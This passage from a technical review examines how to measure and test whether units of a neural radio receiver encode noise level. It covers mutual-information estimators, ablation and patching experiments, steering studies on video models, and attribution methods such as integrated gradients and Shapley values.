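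Raising distances to the power $D$ also causes overflow. A distance of 5 raised to the power 512 is about $10^{358}$, beyond the largest number that standard double precision can store. Tuononen and Hautamäki (2024), in *Improving Numerical Stability of Normalized Mutual Information Estimator on High Dimensions*, avoid this by factoring out the largest distance before taking the power:

$$\ln V = \ln \varepsilon_{\max} + \frac{1}{D}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)^{D}\right)$$

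Every ratio is now at most 1. On Gaussian data, the original calculation failed beyond 256 dimensions per variable, while the new one ran at 512 and gave identical results wherever both ran. The change prevents overflow but doesn't solve the statistical problem. With 10,000 examples, the estimates were too low in one or two dimensions, too high from 4 to 32, and too low again from 64. The receiver baseline already included this fix, so overflow can't explain why that baseline failed.

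Normalization can also reorder the units. *NMINE* (Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki, 2026) warns that dividing by both entropies favors variables with low entropy. Suppose unit A shares 2.0 nats of information with the SNR and has an entropy of 8, unit B shares 1.8 nats and has an entropy of 5, and the SNR's entropy is 3. The normalized scores are 0.41 for A and 0.46 for B, so the less informative unit ranks higher. Dividing only by the SNR's entropy keeps the order, but not normalizing is simpler when ranking units against one quantity.

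### Fitting a Gaussian to the ranks

Ince and colleagues developed a much faster estimator for brain recordings. It replaces each value by its rank among all examples and converts the ranks into the values that a standard Gaussian variable would have at those ranks. If $r$ is the correlation between the converted SNR and the converted activation, the estimate is the exact formula for two Gaussian variables:

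$$\hat{I} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - r^2)$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats of mutual information. Because ranks don't change when a variable is replaced by its logarithm, the researcher needn't worry about skewed activations or the choice between decibels and ratios.

The remaining assumption is that the variables have a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. As *Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network* explains, mutual information equals the negative entropy of the copula. A Gaussian copula has the highest entropy for a given correlation, so apart from sampling error the estimate is a lower bound. This bound can be very low. For example, a channel that responds most strongly at 7.5 dB, the middle of the range, and equally weakly at both ends would have a correlation near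 zero and appear uninformative.

The method extends to several channels by replacing the correlation with covariance matrices. For the means of all 64 channels in B1-PRE plus the SNR, this requires 2,145 variances and covariances, and 40,000 examples are enough to estimate them well. In 64 dimensions, binning would be unworkable and KSG unreliable.

### Training a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones

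Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which trains a neural network for the estimate. The network $T$ receives an SNR and an activation and outputs a number. Half of its training data consists of real pairs, and the other half combines each activation with the SNR of a randomly chosen example. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(q,a)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(q,a)}\right]$$

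With exact averages, this is a lower bound on the mutual information for any $T$. It equals the mutual information when $T$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones, plus any constant. MINE and KSG were both nearly exact for pairs of one-dimensional Gaussian variables, but MINE was clearly more accurate for pairs of 20-dimensional ones.

The average over shuffled pairs is hard to estimate when the mutual information is high, because it then depends on rare pairs that look real. If a unit narrows the SNR to a tenth of its range, one shuffled pair in ten looks real, so the training data include many of them. If the mutual information were 20 nats, only about one in 485 million would. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no lower bound that is reliable for every distribution can exceed the order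 of $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. For 40,000 examples that is about 10.6 nats, which is high enough for measuring information about the SNR but too low for the information in a whole image.

MINE also has practical problems. *CCMI* (2019) reports that MINE's estimates are very sensitive to the network's size, the batch size and the learning rate. In tests by Tuononen and Hautamäki, MINE matched or beat KSG in low and moderate dimensions but detected no mutual information in high-dimensional Gaussian data. Its estimates were often negative for very heavy-tailed data.

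Eerikinharju and colleagues combined MINE with neural estimates of entropy to replace the normalized KSG baseline. On Gaussian data with 5,000 examples, their estimator had a lower average error than KSG in all four settings. In eight dimensions, its average error was 0.092, compared with 0.175 for KSG, though its estimates were too low while KSG's were too high. A full feature map has far more dimensions than these tests covered, and the researchers have not yet applied the estimator to the receiver.

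### Following noise through a diffusion transformer

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, used MINE to follow noise through an image generator. They trained two diffusion transformers to predict the noise pattern added to an image. The two differed only in whether long skip connections linked early layers to late ones. Meng and colleagues suspected that, without these connections, the noise pattern has to pass through the middle layers, where it interferes with the representation of the clean image.

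For each layer, they used MINE to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the noise pattern, and between the activations and a compressed form of the clean image. With skip connections, the middle layers had less information about the noise and more about the image. Because MINE can be sensitive, they ran it in two configurations, one with 512 hidden channels and 600 training steps and the other with 1,024 channels and 1,000 steps. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, extracting the activations again each time. All the runs supported the same conclusion.

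This makes it unlikely that the difference depends on one particular setting. The absolute values are less trustworthy, because a noise pattern is made of thousands of random numbers and could carry hundreds of nats, while even a million examples support a reliable bound of only about 14 nats. Both configurations also averaged each feature map over all positions before estimating, so the repeats don't test the effect of this averaging, which discards most of a pattern whose details vary by position.

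The target also differs from the one in the receiver study. Meng and colleagues measured information about the noise pattern, not the noise level. A layer could discard the pattern and still carry the level, so these results don't show where a diffusion transformer represents the noise level.

### Why the information in two units doesn't add up

Suppose the SNR is either high or low with equal probability, which makes it one bit of information, and two units each take the value 0 or 1. If both units are 1 exactly when the SNR is high, each carries one bit about the SNR, and so do the two together. Now suppose unit 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the SNR, and unit 2 equals unit 1 when the SNR is low and differs from it when the SNR is high. Each unit alone is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 at both SNRs, so it carries no information about the SNR, but the two together determine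 it exactly.

| Arrangement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Informative only together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Redundancy is information that several units share, and synergy is information available only from their combination. In a receiver, synergy could arise if one channel tracked signal power and another tracked noise power. A ranking of single units would put two informative duplicates at the top and both members of a synergistic pair at the bottom. Deleting units starting with the least informative can therefore remove an essential pair early.

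Subtracting the joint information from the sum of the separate amounts gives 1 bit for the duplicates and −1 bit for the synergistic pair. Real units can have both redundancy and synergy, which cancel in this difference. Partial information decomposition is meant to separate them, and *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends it to continuous variables.

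In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) applied the simple difference to a convolutional network that recognizes 2,000 computer-generated faces. They randomly varied the shape and texture of two of these faces and used the Gaussian-copula estimator to measure which features the last hidden layer shared with the output. Only some of the features represented in the layer's first six principal components were also informative about the output. This narrows down which features could matter to the decision, but shared information doesn't prove that the network uses a particular component to produce its output.

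Conditional mutual information, written $I(q;a_2 \mid a_1)$, measures how much information a unit adds about the quantity when another unit's activation is already known. It is zero for a duplicate and one bit for the second member of the synergistic pair. It can also expose a confound, as Ince and colleagues showed in a simulation with two correlated stimuli. A response that depended only on stimulus 1 still shared 0.14 bits of information with stimulus 2, but none once stimulus 1 was known. A researcher could build a ranking by repeatedly adding the unit with the most conditional information given those already chosen. This would skip duplicates, but it could still miss a synergistic pair, because neither member scores well until the other has been chosen.

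## Removing units and changing the value they carry

A unit can share a lot of information with the SNR even if no later layer uses that unit. Ablation tests whether the network depends on the unit. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with a value unrelated to the current input, runs the remaining layers and measures how much worse the output becomes. Testing each unit requires a separate pass through the data, so some researchers instead estimate the effect with attribution scores, which take less computation.

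Ablation can show that the unit matters, but it may matter for something other than the SNR. To test the SNR specifically, the researcher has to change the SNR that the unit encodes and check whether the output changes to match.

### What to put in the unit's place

Zero ablation sets a channel's whole feature map to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the channel's average over the dataset, using either one average for the whole map or one for each position. Resampled ablation replaces it with the same channel's map from another randomly chosen input.

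Setting a channel to zero may give the later layers a value that they never received in training. If a channel's values have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, zero is 15 standard deviations below the mean. Zeroing the channel then shifts every sum that includes it, and the output may suffer even if the channel's variation carried nothing useful. Zero can also be a meaningful reading in a channel that measures noise. In the earlier example of a filter responding to pure noise, the mean after the ReLU was proportional to the noise level, so zero corresponds to no noise. A receiver that used this channel to set its confidence would become far too confident.

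In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) zeroed channels in five text-to-image transformers. Zeroing the channels with the largest average activations made image quality collapse, while zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages had little effect. The comparison is uneven, because zero is far from the usual value of the first group and close to the average of the second. Mean ablation would show how much of the collapse came from the shift alone. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers copied the large channels from one prompt's run into another's, with the same starting noise. The image moved toward the first prompt, which a constant offset wouldn't cause.

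Mean ablation isn't always gentler than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that it did more damage in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero throughout. One possible reason is that many channels output zero over most of an image after a ReLU, so a map of averages is less typical than a map of zeros. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that mean ablation was slightly less harmful in a few of their fully connected networks.

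Resampling avoids abnormal values within the channel, but its combination with other channels can still be abnormal. If one channel comes from a signal at −5 dB and the other 63 come from a signal at 20 dB, the next layer receives a mixture that no real signal produces.

Resampling can also test whether the network uses a channel for a continuous quantity such as SNR. The researcher first replaces the channel's map with one from another signal at the same SNR, which preserves information about the SNR but destroys information about the particular signal. The researcher then repeats the replacement with a map from a signal at any SNR. Any extra damage in the second case comes from the wrong noise level. If both replacements do equal damage, the network was using the channel for something else.

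### Damage at each noise level

The average loss over a dataset can hide the effect of removing a noise estimate, so it's better to plot the loss against the SNR before and after the ablation. The binary signalling example shows what to expect. The transmitter sends $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct soft bit is $2y/\sigma^2$. Suppose that one unit supplies the noise variance, and that mean ablation fixes it at 1, the correct value for 0 dB. Averaging the cross-entropy over the noise gives:

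| SNR | Loss with the correct variance (nats) | Loss with the variance fixed at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 0.65 | 1.74 |
| 0 dB | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 dB | 0.002 | 0.15 |

At −10 dB the ablated receiver is much worse than one that ignores the signal and assigns 50% to every bit, which would have a loss of 0.69. At 10 dB its probabilities are too close to 50%, and its loss is about 66 times the original. At 0 dB the ablation changes nothing, so a researcher who tested only there would conclude that the unit is useless. The sign of $y$ alone determines the best guess, so the share of wrong bits before error correction doesn't change at any SNR, and an experiment that measured only that share would miss the damage.

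An ablation that does damage for unrelated reasons produces a different curve. Suppose it degrades the channel estimate as much as extra noise with a tenth of the signal's power would. At an SNR of 10 dB, this doubles the noise and lowers the effective SNR by 3 dB. At −10 dB, the noise is already ten times as strong as the signal, so the effective SNR drops by only 0.04 dB.

Rescaling the soft bits also helps distinguish the two kinds of damage. The researcher can multiply all the soft bits at a given SNR by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss. In the binary example, this completely repairs the damage from the wrong variance, because the ablation only scaled every soft bit by the same factor. Rescaling can't remove extra noise. With 16-QAM the repair would be approximate, but damage that mostly disappears after rescaling is good evidence that the unit helped set the receiver's confidence.

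Removing several channels usually does some harm whichever channels they are, so the researcher also needs a baseline of random sets. The chosen set of $k$ channels competes against many random sets of $k$ channels from the same layer, with the same kind of ablation and the same signals. If $r$ out of $M$ random sets do at least as much damage, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{r+1}{M+1}$$

With 500 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. The random sets should match the selected set in number of channels and have activations of similar size and variance, so that ablating either disturbs the next layer about equally. Matching only the number of channels may not be enough, as the uneven comparison in the image generators shows.

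### The dispute over single units

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether informative units are also important. The main experiments use image classification, where the target is a class label instead of a continuous quantity.

Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

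$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers zeroed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much the network's loss rose.

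The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095 on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Selectivity misses units that carry a little information about many classes, but repeating the analysis with mutual information gave similar results. These results directly challenge using information scores as a guide to importance.

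Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed single units from networks that recognize objects or places. In a place-recognition network, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. There are 365 classes, so a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

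For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. That figure is somewhat inflated. Each class had only 200 test images, so the measured drops are noisy, and the largest of 365 noisy drops will be above zero even for a harmless unit. A better control was to rotate the layer's coordinates at random and remove one rotated coordinate at a time. Removing a real unit hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, so the effect isn't just a result of searching through many classes.

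Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on the class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%. Removing units in a random sequence had a negligible effect. A search for the most harmful units is bound to reduce accuracy more than a random sequence does, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the search alone.

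For a receiver, ranges of SNR take the place of classes. A channel could be essential between −10 and −5 dB and irrelevant elsewhere, and averaging over the whole 35 dB range would make its effect look seven times smaller.

Amjad and colleagues explained the weak correlations differently. They trained fully connected networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, with 35 to 50 random initializations for each setting, and calculated the mutual information between each neuron and the class. Then they removed neurons cumulatively in order of information. When they ranked all the neurons in a digit network together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. When they ranked each layer separately, this mostly did less damage than random removal.

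This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a relationship that holds within each one. Neurons in the first layer individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer needed them to build its features. Neurons in the second layer carried more information but were often redundant. Removing neurons by a pooled ranking therefore eliminated most of the first layer before any of the second. For the receiver, it is better to compare channels within a layer, because a low score for a whole early layer is little evidence of whether later layers need it.

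Within a layer, the positive relationship was clear in networks with ReLUs but weaker in those with S-shaped activation functions or batch normalization. DeepRx has ReLUs, but it also has batch normalization and is convolutional, while Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected networks. Their result therefore gives limited support for pruning DeepRx by information.

### What redundancy hides

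One of the CIFAR-10 networks had 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer. The 100 most informative were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative before the network could no longer classify. In such a layer, removing a single neuron has almost no visible effect, even if the neuron carries useful information. The third hidden layer was much less redundant. About 70 of its 250 neurons were active, and removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect.

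If two channels in a receiver carry the same noise estimate and the next layer can use either, a single-unit test will make each look harmless to remove, but removing both deletes the estimate. Amjad and colleagues cite experiments in which removing pairs of neurons often did more damage than the two single removals added together. Cumulative ablation, which removes units one after another without restoring them, reveals this redundancy. The result depends on the order of removal, so it helps to repeat the test with several orders.

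Ablation has another limit, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tried to get around. Removing a unit from a trained network shows what happens when a network loses something it learned to work with. It doesn't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit. They therefore added the average selectivity of the units to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

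A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selective units and a positive one rewards them. In an 18-layer residual network trained on small ImageNet pictures, setting $\alpha = -1$ reduced selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

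Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had moved the selectivity into combinations of units, where the measure wouldn't detect it. The most selective linear combinations they found had become less selective too. Their networks therefore didn't need strongly selective units, although a network trained without the penalty may still rely on the ones it has.

Someone could train DeepRx with a similar penalty on the correlation between each channel's mean and the SNR. If its soft bits were as good as without the penalty, the task wouldn't require individual channels that track the SNR. That would be consistent with results from bias-free denoisers, which can adapt to noise without a unit that measures it.

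### A denoiser and 500 random sets

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, made the comparison with random sets on a convolutional diffusion model with some attention layers. They studied sensitivity to visual illusions rather than the noise level. They used 35 pictures in which two patches have the same color but look different to people because of their surroundings. They defined the internal signal as the difference between the network's activations at the two patches.

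In one middle layer, 140 of the 512 channels differed in their response to the patches by at least half a standard deviation. Zeroing all 140 reduced the signal in the following layer by 43.8%. Zeroing 500 random sets of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, with the middle 95% of results ranging from a 21.4% increase to a 28.2% reduction. The p-value for the chosen set was 0.008. Without the random sets, a 25% reduction might have been mistaken for an effect specific to the chosen channels, although some random sets reduce the signal by that much.

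The 43.8% figure overestimates the typical effect because the researchers chose the channels using the same 35 pictures they tested on. When they chose the channels on 34 pictures and tested on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%. With five larger test groups, it was 8.7%. Both reductions fall within the range of the random sets, but the comparison is loose because the random figures describe all 35 pictures together. Scoring the chosen and random sets on the same held-out pictures would allow a direct comparison.

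Zeroing the 140 channels changed the reconstructed image 18% to 21% more than zeroing random sets did at the two main noise levels. In the following layer, where the illusion signal was strongest, zeroing the 140 most sensitive channels changed the image 9% to 14% less than zeroing random sets did. These percentages are rough because each noise level had only five random sets as a baseline, but they show why an ablation should be judged by its effect on the network's actual task. In DeepRx, an ablation could sharply raise a later probe's error while barely changing the soft bits.

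### Could channels 46 and 57 go?

Tuononen and colleagues suggested removing channels 46 and 57 from B1-PRE, and their only evidence was that probes predict the SNR poorly from them. If both channels are nearly silent, the suggestion is probably right, but if they carry something else, such as the phase of the radio channel or how fast it changes, removing them could do real harm.

The missing test is to ablate the two channels and measure the receiver's performance. It should ablate them separately and together, because either could compensate for the loss of the other. It should measure the cross-entropy of the soft bits and the errors left after decoding, at each SNR from −10 to 25 dB, and for fast-moving users and long delay spreads. Zero ablation matches pruning most closely, since a deleted channel contributes nothing to the next layer. Comparing it with mean ablation would show whether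 any damage comes from losing a channel's average value, which a change to the biases could restore.

B1-PRE has 64 channels and therefore 2,016 possible pairs. Ablation requires no training, so a researcher could test them all. If removing channels 46 and 57 did less damage than removing nearly any other pair, the probe scores would have been a good guide to which channels to prune. If most pairs were equally harmless to remove, the layer would have spare capacity, and pruning could have started with most other pairs instead.

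The claim that removal does no harm also needs a tolerance chosen in advance, because a small test could easily miss a difference that matters. For example, the tolerance could be that the receiver needs at most 0.1 dB more SNR to reach the same error rate. A researcher who retrains the network after pruning should also report the results from before retraining. Good performance after retraining shows that a smaller receiver is possible, but the remaining channels may have taken over a function that channels 46 and 57 used to perform.

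Removing two of the 64 channels would save only about 3% of the weights in the convolution that takes B1-PRE as input. The layers before B1 would still have to compute both channels for the skip connection. Because the skip connection still carries both channels, a harmless ablation in B1-PRE doesn't show that the rest of the network ignores the ablated channel.

### Inserting a value from another noise level

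Replacing an activation with one recorded at a different noise level gives a more specific test than removal. The researcher takes two versions of one transmission that differ only in noise level, at 5 dB and 15 dB. The network first processes the 15 dB version, and the researcher records the activations $a_{15}$. It then processes the 5 dB version with the chosen channels replaced:

$$\tilde{a} = (1 - m) \odot a_{5} + m \odot a_{15}$$

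The mask $m$ is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. If $c$ is some measure of the output, the share of the expected change is

$$F = \frac{c(\tilde{a}) - c(a_5)}{c(a_{15}) - c(a_5)}$$

A share of 0 means the replacement had no effect on the measure, and a share of 1 means it had the same effect as actually raising the SNR by 10 dB. If the measure is 2 at 5 dB, 12 at 15 dB and 4 after the replacement, the share is 0.2. The share can be negative or greater than 1. When the denominator is close to zero, the ratio becomes erratic, so it is safer to average the numerator and denominator over many signals before dividing.

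The choice of measure matters because a map recorded at 15 dB contains both a cleaner copy of the signal and signs of lower noise. The two effects are easy to separate in binary signalling. Here the measure is the average soft bit, with a positive sign when it favors the transmitted bit.

| Inserted from 15 dB | Average soft bit | $F$ | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3 | 0 | 3.8% |
| The noise variance only | 63 | 1 | 3.8% |
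| The received symbol only | 6.3 | 0 | almost none |
| Both | 63 | 1 | almost none |

If a channel in DeepRx carries a noise estimate that the network uses, inserting its map from the 15 dB run into the 5 dB run should make the soft bits more confident without making them more accurate. If the errors fall as well, the channel has supplied a cleaner signal. Inserting the 5 dB map into the 15 dB run is also worth testing, since a network may respond strongly to signs of noise and weakly to their absence.

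Shares for single channels don't always add up to the share for a group. Suppose two channels both carry an estimate of the SNR. If the next layer averages them, replacing either one gives a share of 0.5. If it takes the larger of the two, replacing either one with its 15 dB value gives 1. If it takes the smaller, replacing either one alone gives 0, and replacing both gives 1. A low share for one channel may therefore reflect how later layers combine the channels.

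A low share may also mean that the experiment can't detect anything. Ranka and Chopra used the same kind of ratio to test whether activations from an illusion picture would alter the brightness of a matching picture without the illusion. The share was about zero in all four models they tested, and they concluded that the illusion signal never reaches the image. But their control also failed. They shifted the activations in one patch by two standard deviations, which was meant to brighten it, and got a median share of 0.002. In this one-step version of the test, almost no inserted change reached the pixels. Runs with 20 steps also gave shares near zero, so the conclusion may be right, but the failed control weakens the evidence for it.

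The receiver allows an exact positive control. Replacing everything that enters B1, including what the skip connection carries, must give a share of 1, because all the later layers then receive what they would have received at 15 dB. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code. Replacing all 64 channels of B1-PRE but leaving the skip connection alone shows the largest effect this layer can have, and that limit is a better reference than 1 for the shares of single channels.

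### Steering motion in video models

Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations instead of inserting recorded activations. The pattern often comes from a linear probe, whose weights define the direction in which the predicted quantity increases fastest. The researcher can vary the size of the added pattern smoothly, which suits a continuous quantity. The clearest recent attempts with physical quantities concern motion in video. These studies use large transformers, not convolutional receivers, and motion has little in common with noise, so they are useful mainly for their methods.

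In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied encoders, which turn a video into internal features without generating a new one. To test how widely an encoder distributes information about the direction of motion, they trained a linear probe on simulated videos of a rolling ball, removed the direction in activation space that the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. About a third of the way through the network, they could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before probe accuracy fell to chance.

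Steering along a single probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the intended angle, when random guessing would give 90. Steering along all the probe directions reduced the error to under half a degree. An angle needs at least two numbers, such as its sine and cosine, which partly explains why one direction failed. But steering within a two-dimensional circle of direction-sensitive neurons didn't work either, so the encoder seems to spread the angle across many dimensions. SNR lies on a line, so it might need fewer dimensions. If it is similarly spread out, no single channel will carry much of it, and a researcher would have to test groups of channels.

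In this experiment, the researchers measured the direction that a probe decoded after steering. If the probe reads only the dimensions that the researchers just set, it will decode the new angle whether or not the encoder uses those dimensions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the encoder stores direction than of how the encoder uses it.

In the same paper, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby patches of video in the layers where direction becomes readable, with still-image classification as a good control for general damage. The $R^2$ of the direction probe fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%, but it dropped to 11.2% when they blocked attention over much larger distances. An ablation can be specific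 at one strength and cause general damage at another, so it helps to test several strengths. In a receiver, hard decisions on the phase bits could serve as the control task, because they depend much less on the noise level than the confidence of the soft bits does.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) tested steering on generated videos. They trained linear probes on three video generators, using simulated scenes with known speeds, directions and gravity. Then they tried to change the direction of a ball that would otherwise have rolled left, so that it rolled right. They kept the starting noise fixed and pushed the activations toward the probe's rightward pattern during the early, noisiest part of generation. The pattern had a separate vector for each patch of the video.

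In all three models, pushing toward the rightward pattern made the ball roll right more often than asking for rightward motion in the text prompt. The prompt worked for 30% of the videos in one model, and for 1.7% and 4% in the other two. Because the generated motion changed, this is stronger evidence that the models use the pattern than a decoded angle would be. Pushing toward the leftward pattern never made the ball roll right, but this control is weak because the ball was already rolling left. Testing random patterns of the same size would show how often any large disturbance reverses the motion.

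Kneifl and colleagues could steer only direction. They could read speed and gravity accurately, but only from averages over many patches, and adding one averaged vector to every patch didn't produce usable videos. The averaged probes may have lost the spatial detail that an intervention needs, so this failure doesn't show that the models ignore speed or gravity. Kneifl and colleagues also cite another 2026 study of video generators, in which layers with more decodable activations did not consistently have more influence on the output.

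SNR allows a finer test than a reversal from left to right, which has only two outcomes. A researcher could fix the input at 5 dB and push a channel in DeepRx toward the values it usually takes at 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB. If the network uses the channel as a measure of SNR, the confidence of the soft bits should rise with each higher target and match the original output at 5 dB. Random pushes of the same size should not produce this ordered rise.

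## Turning per-example scores into a ranking for the whole network

The choice of local score determines what a global ranking measures, and the rule for combining the scores determines which examples count most.

### Prediction errors and contributions to the output

The receiver study's local scores are squared errors, and their average is the mean squared error, so the local and global scores measure the same thing.

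The average of an attribution is harder to interpret because contributions to an output can be positive or negative. Suppose a channel raises the confidence of the soft bits by 3 on one signal and lowers it by 3 on another. Its average contribution is 0, although it affected the confidence on both signals. The average size of its contributions is 3, but removing the channel wouldn't change the average confidence by 3.

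Contributions to the loss are easier to average. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, score an input variable $j$ on example $i$ by comparing the errors of two models:

$$\Delta_j(i) = \frac{(y_i - f_{-j}(x_i))^2 - (y_i - f(x_i))^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here $f$ is the best model that uses all the variables, and $f_{-j}$ is the best model without variable $j$. The average of $\Delta_j$ is the drop in $R^2$ from removing variable $j$. For a hidden unit, the corresponding local score is the rise in the network's loss on one example after ablating the unit, without retraining. The average of these scores is the rise in mean loss over the dataset.

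Both kinds of contribution favor network channels that strongly affect the soft bits, whether or not those channels encode the SNR. A network channel that carries only the phase of the radio channel could therefore score highly.

### Dividing one output among the units

Let $c$ be a measure of the output for one signal, such as the average size of its soft bits. The cheapest attribution multiplies each value in a channel's feature map by the derivative of $c$ with respect to that value, then adds up the products:

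$$s_u = \sum_p a_{u,p}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial a_{u,p}}$$

The sum runs over the positions $p$ in the map. This score, gradient times activation, estimates how much $c$ would fall if the channel were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all units.

The estimate assumes that $c$ changes linearly with the activations, which often isn't true. Suppose two channels each output a single number, with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$, and $c = \min(a_1 + a_2, 1)$. The sum is 2, so a small change in either number doesn't affect $c$, and both scores are 0. But setting both channels to zero would lower $c$ from 1 to 0. Ablating one channel at a time would also miss this effect, because either channel alone is enough to keep $c$ at 1.

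Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations*, applied it to hidden layers, with all activations at zero as the baseline. If $h$ contains a layer's activations and $G$ is the rest of the network, the score of neuron $u$ is

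$$s_u = h_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\alpha h)}{\partial h_u}\, d\alpha$$

In the two-channel example, the derivative is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each channel scores 0.5. The scores always add up to $G(h) - G(0)$, which is 1 here. But the zero baseline has the same weaknesses as zero ablation.

Relevance propagation starts with the value of the output and distributes it backward, layer by layer. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight into neuron $k$ of the next layer, and $z_k$ the total input to neuron $k$, including its bias. The basic rule is

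$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

Adding up $R_j$ over a feature map gives the channel's relevance to that one output. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use such scores to find which channels mattered for an image classifier's prediction. For one photograph of a woodpecker, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture. They also found that inputs that strongly activate a channel aren't always those for which it is most relevant.

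In a network with ReLUs, the basic relevance propagation rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. If $R_k$ equals $z_k$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $z_k$, then $z_k$ cancels in the formula, and $R_j$ becomes $a_j$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$. In practice, the scores can become very large when $z_k$ is close to zero. For example, if contributions of 5 and −4.9 leave $z_k = 0.1$, and $R_k$ is 0.2, the rule splits 0.2 into 10 and −9.8. A common fix adds a small constant to the denominator, but a constant of 0.1 would halve both scores here. *REACH* (Ngorima, Helberg and Davel, 2026) avoids relevance propagation partly because the main path and the skip connection of a residual block can nearly cancel when they are added.

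Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the units in the set $S$ keep their actual activations and all others have replacement values. With $m$ units in the set $U$, the score is

$$\phi_u = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{u\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{u\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A unit's score is its average effect over all possible orders of restoring the units. In the two-channel example, restoring channel 1 first raises $c$ from 0 to 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.5.

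As Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, only Shapley values have all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable units get equal scores, units that never affect the output get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each output. Because of the last property, a unit's signed average score is its share of the average change in output.

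The 64 channels in B1-PRE have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ subsets, so practical programs sample them at random. The result also depends on the replacement values, as in an ablation.

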